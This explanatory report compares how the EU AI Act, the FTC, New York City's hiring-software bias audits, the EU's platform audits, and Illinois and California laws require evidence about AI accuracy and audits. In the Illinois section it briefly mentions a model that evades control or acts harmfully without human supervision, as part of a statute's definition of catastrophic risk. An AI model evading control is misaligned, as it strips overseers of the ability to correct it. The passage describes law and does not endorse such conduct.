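Article 11 requires a technical file, which under Annex IV must include the design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the test methods, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must state the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people it is meant for. The provider must also describe any changes planned in advance. Much as under the FDA's plans, these changes don't require a new assessment.

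Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, without setting a number. The provider chooses a measure and declares the result in the instructions for use. A miss rate of 10% might be appropriate for software that sorts scans for a radiologist to read, but far too high for software that replaces the radiologist. The Act leaves that judgment first to the provider and then to anyone who checks the provider's work.

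Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, changes and incidents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers similar procedures, but the Article 17 procedures must ensure compliance with the Act.

Other articles of the Act require automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) compares these duties with American evidence law and argues that courts should presume an AI result inadmissible if its provider lacks the technical file. The Act contains no such rule and doesn't bind American courts, but a file written before a dispute would be valuable evidence.

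### Who checks, and what they may see

A "conformity assessment" is the procedure for showing that a system meets these requirements. For some systems it involves a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as face recognition, that fully follows official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
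| Biometric system, if those standards don't exist or the provider follows only some of them | A notified body |
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other listed uses | The provider |
| AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body for that product |

(If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.)

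In Europe, the tuberculosis software would need to be assessed by a notified body because it is a medical device, but a program that rejects job applicants would not. A provider of a system on the list can also decide that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, as long as the provider documents its reasons and the system doesn't profile people.

Annex VII sets out what a notified body may inspect:

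1. It examines the quality management system and the technical file.
2. If it needs to, it gets full access to the training and test data, possibly through a remote connection.
3. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own.
4. It can examine the trained model itself, including the weights, but only if every other reasonable method has failed and it gives reasons for the request.
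5. After issuing a certificate, it audits the provider periodically and can test the system again.

This order works better for checking ordinary accuracy than for finding rare failures, where access to the weights helps most. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

### Dates and missing standards

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally don't have to comply until their design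 changes significantly.

One reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. "An appropriate level of accuracy" is hard to plan for, and a standard could specify how to measure it. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard also gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

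Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act. Their first major one, EN 18286, covers quality management. adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it should eventually give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Publication alone doesn't make a standard harmonised. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must first review each standard and then list it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert lists EN 18286 as a harmonised standard in force since October 2026, but CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marked it "Not Harmonized" in June. An auditor should therefore look for the standard in the Official Journal before giving a company credit for following it.

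The other standards are further behind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists those on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development. If the Act's requirements applied today, a face recognition company would probably need a notified body, because the standards it would otherwise follow aren't finished.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if members support it at the consultation stage. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. Companies may therefore have to follow a first version with flaws that were pointed out during the consultation. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process, which also included a smaller drafting group,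 could undermine consensus.

### Workado and the 98% claim

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but it doesn't approve AI products. In its view, even a true accuracy claim can break the law if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the FTC alleged that an accuracy claim by Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text, was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it at the time.

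Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose writing. Workado also claimed to have trained the model on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary of the allegations says the company trained it almost exclusively on academic writing. Using a narrow training set is legal, but it mattered here because Workado sold the detector to ordinary consumers and advertised the breadth of its training as a reason to trust it.

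An FTC official said the AI-text detector "did no better than a coin toss", CyberScoop reports. The 53% accuracy figure doesn't show whether the detector mostly mislabeled human writing as AI-generated or mostly missed AI text.

It was still enough to discredit the advertisement, which takes far fewer cases than proving it. If the detector had been 98% accurate on such writing, a test of 20 independent texts would have had less than a one in a billion chance of finding 9 or more errors. To show with 95% confidence that the detector was at least 98% accurate, Workado would have needed at least 149 texts, even if the detector made no errors.

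The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado may not advertise how well its detector works unless the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years. The order doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, so Workado could legally advertise 53% accuracy if it had good evidence for it. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) warns that the standard of evidence for AI is still developing but will probably include information about both training and testing.

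### IntelliVision and later policy

The FTC was more specific in its case against the face recognition company IntelliVision, which it settled a few months before proposing the Workado order. IntelliVision had claimed that its software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images came from only about 100,000 people, with altered copies making up the rest. In NIST's tests, IntelliVision's algorithms weren't among the 100 most accurate, and their error rates differed between groups.

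The FTC's January 2025 order requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or bias. Qualified people must do the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the date, method and result of every test, how many images and people it used, where they came from and how it altered the images. It must also keep anything that contradicts the results. An auditor could use much the same list for any face recognition test. But both companies settled, so no court has ruled on whether the FTC's standard of evidence is right.

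Federal policy changed between the two final orders. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review earlier orders and seek to change any that placed an undue burden on AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr case concerned what customers could do with the tool, not an accuracy claim. The FTC finalized the Workado order after the plan was published, which suggests the agency still saw false accuracy figures as ordinary deception.

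### The three approaches compared

| | FDA, before sale | EU AI Act, before and after sale | FTC, after a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Model description, version tested, study plan and any planned changes; usually no check of the quality system in a 510(k) review | Quality management system, technical file, logs and monitoring | Evidence must exist when the company makes the claim, and the company must keep it |
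| Inputs | Test data separate from training data and representative of patients; source of the correct answers | Data relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible; biases examined | No general rule; matters if the company makes claims about its data or tests the product on the wrong kind |
| Errors | Results against a pass mark set in advance, with subgroup analysis | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared in the instructions; accuracy for relevant groups in the file | Whatever figure the company advertises |
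| Who tests | Usually the company; FDA staff review the results | The provider, and sometimes a notified body | The company; the FTC can point to other tests |

A company can avoid the FTC's demand for accuracy evidence by not advertising an accuracy figure, but the FDA's demand applies even if the company leaves its miss rate out of its advertising. The FDA also publishes summaries like Aidoc's. Under the AI Act, a buyer receives the declared accuracy with the instructions, but the provider doesn't have to publish the technical file.

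### Cost and delay

Businesses complain that evidence of this kind takes time and money, and that patients wait while companies collect it. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the FDA's paper on generative AI, warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear the costs. It still supports some regulation, with the evidence required depending on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that only sorts scans would then face a lighter test than one that orders treatment. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice.

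Estimates of the cost in Europe vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act, put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000. Much of the gap comes from whether the business needs a new quality management system. The tuberculosis company would already have one because medical device law requires it, but a start-up selling its first hiring tool might not.

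### Marking their own homework

Critics of the AI Act think it leaves too much to companies. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that an outside body should generally assess high-risk AI before sale. The Commission had proposed self-assessment for most of the listed uses because few people yet had the expertise to audit AI, and lawmakers kept that approach. As a result, a company can declare its own hiring software accurate enough, using a measure it chose and data it collected.

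A provider that assesses itself under the Act must still keep the technical file for ten years, and authorities can demand it. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. As under the FTC's approach, the first outsider to check the accuracy figure for hiring software may not do so until the product has rejected thousands of applicants. But the EU requires the provider to have documented how it tested the software, even if it never advertised a figure.

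Using a notified body doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since the provider normally chooses and pays it. The FDA's reviewers don't depend on a company for their next contract, but they mostly judge a test that the company designed and ran. None of the three systems routinely has an outsider run a test on cases the company has never seen. An employer buying hiring software could ask for such a test in the contract, along with the signed test reports that the Act will require the provider to keep.

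## What must an audit report contain where a law requires the audit?

An employer who wants an outside test of hiring software usually has to negotiate one with the seller, but a few laws require outside audits. New York City requires them for certain hiring software, and the European Union requires them for the largest online platforms. Illinois will require them for the largest developers of advanced AI from 2028. California has instead passed laws about the auditors. These laws differ greatly in what the auditor must report, but none sets a maximum error rate.

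### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from using certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the software within the past year. The requirement took effect in July 2023.

The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the software. During the audit, they can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor, and it supplies the data. The data should normally be "historical data", meaning records of how the software treated real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, as long as the published summary explains why test data was used and where it came from.

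Before using the software, the employer must publish the following on its website:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the software;
- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of applicants in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in each combination of them;
- each category's selection rate and impact ratio, which are explained below;
- the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

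The employer doesn't have to publish anything about how the vendor built the software, what data the vendor trained it on or how often the software is wrong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide what access and evidence to seek, and that they don't specify whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process.

New York's law also sets no pass mark, so its bias audit is closer to a measurement than to an audit as ISO defines one. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require an employer to act on a disparity the auditor finds, though an applicant can still sue for discrimination under other laws.

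### What an impact ratio measures

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 110 of them for an interview:

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.75 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so for women it is 30% ÷ 40%, or 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and that New York doesn't require employers to meet it.

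None of the figures in the table depends on whether the software chose the right people. Suppose 80 of the men and 30 of the women could do the job well. If the software selected those 110 people, it made no mistakes. If it selected 80 other men and 30 other women, it made 220 mistakes among 300 applicants, an error rate of 73%. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases. Random selection would probably produce a better ratio than selection without mistakes, because it would tend to pick the same share of each group.

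The city had a practical reason to use selection rates, which an auditor can calculate by counting how many people applied and how many were selected. To calculate an error rate, the auditor would also need to know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and employers almost never find that out.

But the employer doesn't have to publish any estimate of uncertainty, and the counts can be small. With 80 men and 30 women selected, the 95% interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.53 to 1.06, so the data are compatible with a large disadvantage for women or with none. In one of the city's worked examples, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but the summary must then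 explain why and still give the group's numbers.

If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a disparity among the people who get interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers' thresholds vary widely, so a reader can't assume the median is close to the cutoff an employer uses.

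### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits because the city kept no central list. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were all for race, or for race and sex together. An audit can include more than 20 groups, some of them tiny, so chance probably explains some of the low ratios.

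Missing data could matter more than chance. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those who could be counted. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates each group could have had. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and all *x* applicants of unknown race or sex also belong to it, its true selection rate is between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

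For example, suppose another 50 people of unknown sex had applied for the job above. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 30 ÷ 150, or 20%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If the software selected them all, the ratio would be 1.33. By this method, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, because unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%.

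About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real job applications. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither dataset is evidence of how the software treats real people.

Even real data may come mostly from other companies. An employer can rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it contributed its own records or has never used the software. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and some employers' reports seemed to contain results from the same analysis. Most audits didn't identify the job the software was for, and 86% didn't give the date the employer started using it, although the law requires that date.

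Auditors also applied the city's formula in different ways. An impact ratio cannot be above 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit from that firm in which a tool had failed.

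### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues' study of employers' postings, found only 13 different audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give applicants. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8. That may be partly because employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them, though the study can't show this.

The study's title refers to how hard it is to tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the software's score the same weight as a manager's opinion can therefore decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders can rarely check how it weighed the two. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest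 American companies. Nearly all of these companies use software to handle applications, but nobody knows how many use it in a way the law covers.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published findings on the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of those may not be violations, but the gap suggests that the department's review was not thorough. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

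The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants rejected by software may also not know to complain if the employer hasn't given notice that it uses the software. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of illegal use could cost an employer more than $500,000.

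The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's requirements, such as handling complaints, assessing risks to users and explaining how the platform recommends posts.

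Article 37 settles several questions that New York left open. The platform must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The platform pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services related to the audit in the year before or after the audit.

The report must describe what the auditor examined, the methods used and the main findings, and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor couldn't examine something, the report must explain why. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend changes and a timetable for making them. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't.

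A 2024 regulation on how to conduct these audits requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. It also lets auditors run experiments on a platform's algorithms. For example, an auditor could submit posts in Polish and see which ones the software removes.

Of the four places, the EU comes closest to requiring evidence about errors. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any software they use to moderate content, and the largest must do so separately for each official EU language. So an auditor has to check whether the platform published these figures.

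But the DSA doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate. Suppose the software removes 1,000 posts, users appeal against 100 of the removals, and the platform restores 40 posts. It could report an error rate of 4% of removals or 40% of appeals. Neither figure includes harmful posts that the software left up, or wrongful removals that nobody appealed against.

The overall opinion is negative if the auditor finds that the platform broke even one of the duties examined. Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, were negative overall. Because a platform that forgot to publish one document would get the same overall opinion as one that ignored most of the law, readers should look at the separate conclusions on each duty. The European Commission and a national regulator receive the full report, while the public gets a version from which the platform can remove confidential information.

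### Illinois's audits of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York State regulate the same companies but have no equivalent requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

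The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published with parts blacked out. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

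The auditor's report must contain:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with the relevant section of the Act;
2. any material departures from it, with an explanation, the reasons and any recommendations;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
4. the names of the people who took part in the audit;
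5. how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Most of these requirements concern process. The auditor has to describe the information behind the audit, but doesn't have to describe the data the developer used to train its models. The Act sets no error rate and doesn't require the auditor to run a model.

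The developer also writes many of the criteria. The section the auditor checks requires each developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay release if the model answers more than 60% of a set of expert questions correctly. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and followed the release rule. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 60% is a sensible limit, or whether the questions would reveal a dangerous model.

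The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain harmful acts by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. A chatbot that gave thousands of patients wrong answers about their medicines would not normally qualify. The audit also does not cover the Act's rules on reporting serious safety incidents, because those are in a different section.

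The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The two offices can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact the version they see too, so they may be unable to check a finding that depends on a trade secret.

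A developer that skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue, so a member of the public who reads an unfavourable report can't sue the developer under the Act.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires a company to get an audit, but both define a "covered AI audit" as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory test that only measures the tuberculosis software's miss rate for a clinic would probably fall outside this definition.

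Under AB 1405, the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to list their certifications and the standards they apply, and to explain the basis for any claim about how accurate, reliable or valid their methods are. For example, an auditor who advertises that its tests catch 95% of failures would have to explain how it got that figure, though it could redact trade secrets. This is the only mention of accuracy in either law, and it concerns the auditor's methods, not the AI.

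The auditor's report must give the scope, the results and the documents that support them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including important gaps in evidence or access. AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, so a company could refuse to hand over its test data, but the auditor would then have to report a material gap. The auditor only has to give the report to the company, so a customer might never see it.

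AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work or taking on an audit where a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A person who worked on the relevant system for the company can't audit it for 12 months, and auditors can't seek a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor could go easy on the company in the hope of a job offer soon after. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead.

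SB 813 creates a second, voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the state must decide how to choose them and when to suspend them. Applicants will propose their own tests and measures. The state must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Independent verification organizations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Each must report to the state every year on its methods and on changes in funding that affect its independence, but doesn't have to report its audit findings.

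### The four approaches compared

The California column covers AB 1405, which has the more detailed rules on reports.

| | New York City | EU platforms | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | Duties under the DSA | One section of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Access | Data from the employer or vendor | All relevant data and premises | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules | No right of access, but the report must state material gaps |
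| Process | Nothing | How the platform carries out its duties | Internal controls and departures from the rules | Whether the company followed its own safety rules |
| Inputs | Source of the applicants' data | Evidence behind the findings | Kind of information reviewed | Documents behind the results |
| Errors | Selection rates only | Whether the platform published accuracy figures for moderation software | Nothing | Nothing |
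| Who reads it | The public gets a summary | Regulators, and the public after redaction | State officials and the public, after redaction | The company |

New York's audits produce numbers but almost no information about process, while Illinois's will produce information about process but few numbers. The tuberculosis clinics need both, so neither kind of audit would be enough for them.

### Should the standards come first?

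The trade groups that opposed AB 1405 wanted clear standards for audits before the state regulated them. Without standards, two auditors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions, and the company could hire the more lenient one. Companies might also spend a lot on reports that nobody knows how to interpret.

This objection has some merit in Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants already have standards for checking whether a company obeyed a rule, and these will help with much of the work, but they don't explain how to tell whether a test for dangerous abilities is any good. California's law allows for this gap, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

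An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to develop minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law leaves out the commission.

Supporters of early audits can reply that people learn what a standard should contain by doing audits, and New York's experience supports them. The city published two drafts of its rules and took comments on both, yet auditors still calculated the impact ratio in different ways. Researchers discovered this only because employers had published their audits. Gerchick and colleagues then made ten recommendations for future laws, including a public archive of audits, a standard format and a version number for each tool. Some auditing firms have also proposed improvements.

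Practice alone is not enough, though. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were still reporting false readings after more than a decade of yearly audits. In New York, the city's reviewers missed most of the potential problems the Comptroller found. Auditors are more likely to develop good standards if outsiders can read their reports and compare their methods. Illinois's redacted reports should allow some of this, but California's may not, because only the company has to receive them.

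It therefore seems reasonable to require audits before the standards are settled, as long as nobody treats the early conclusions as proof that a system is safe. California came close to treating them that way. An early version of SB 813 would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its AI, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an AI was audited against a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm it caused.
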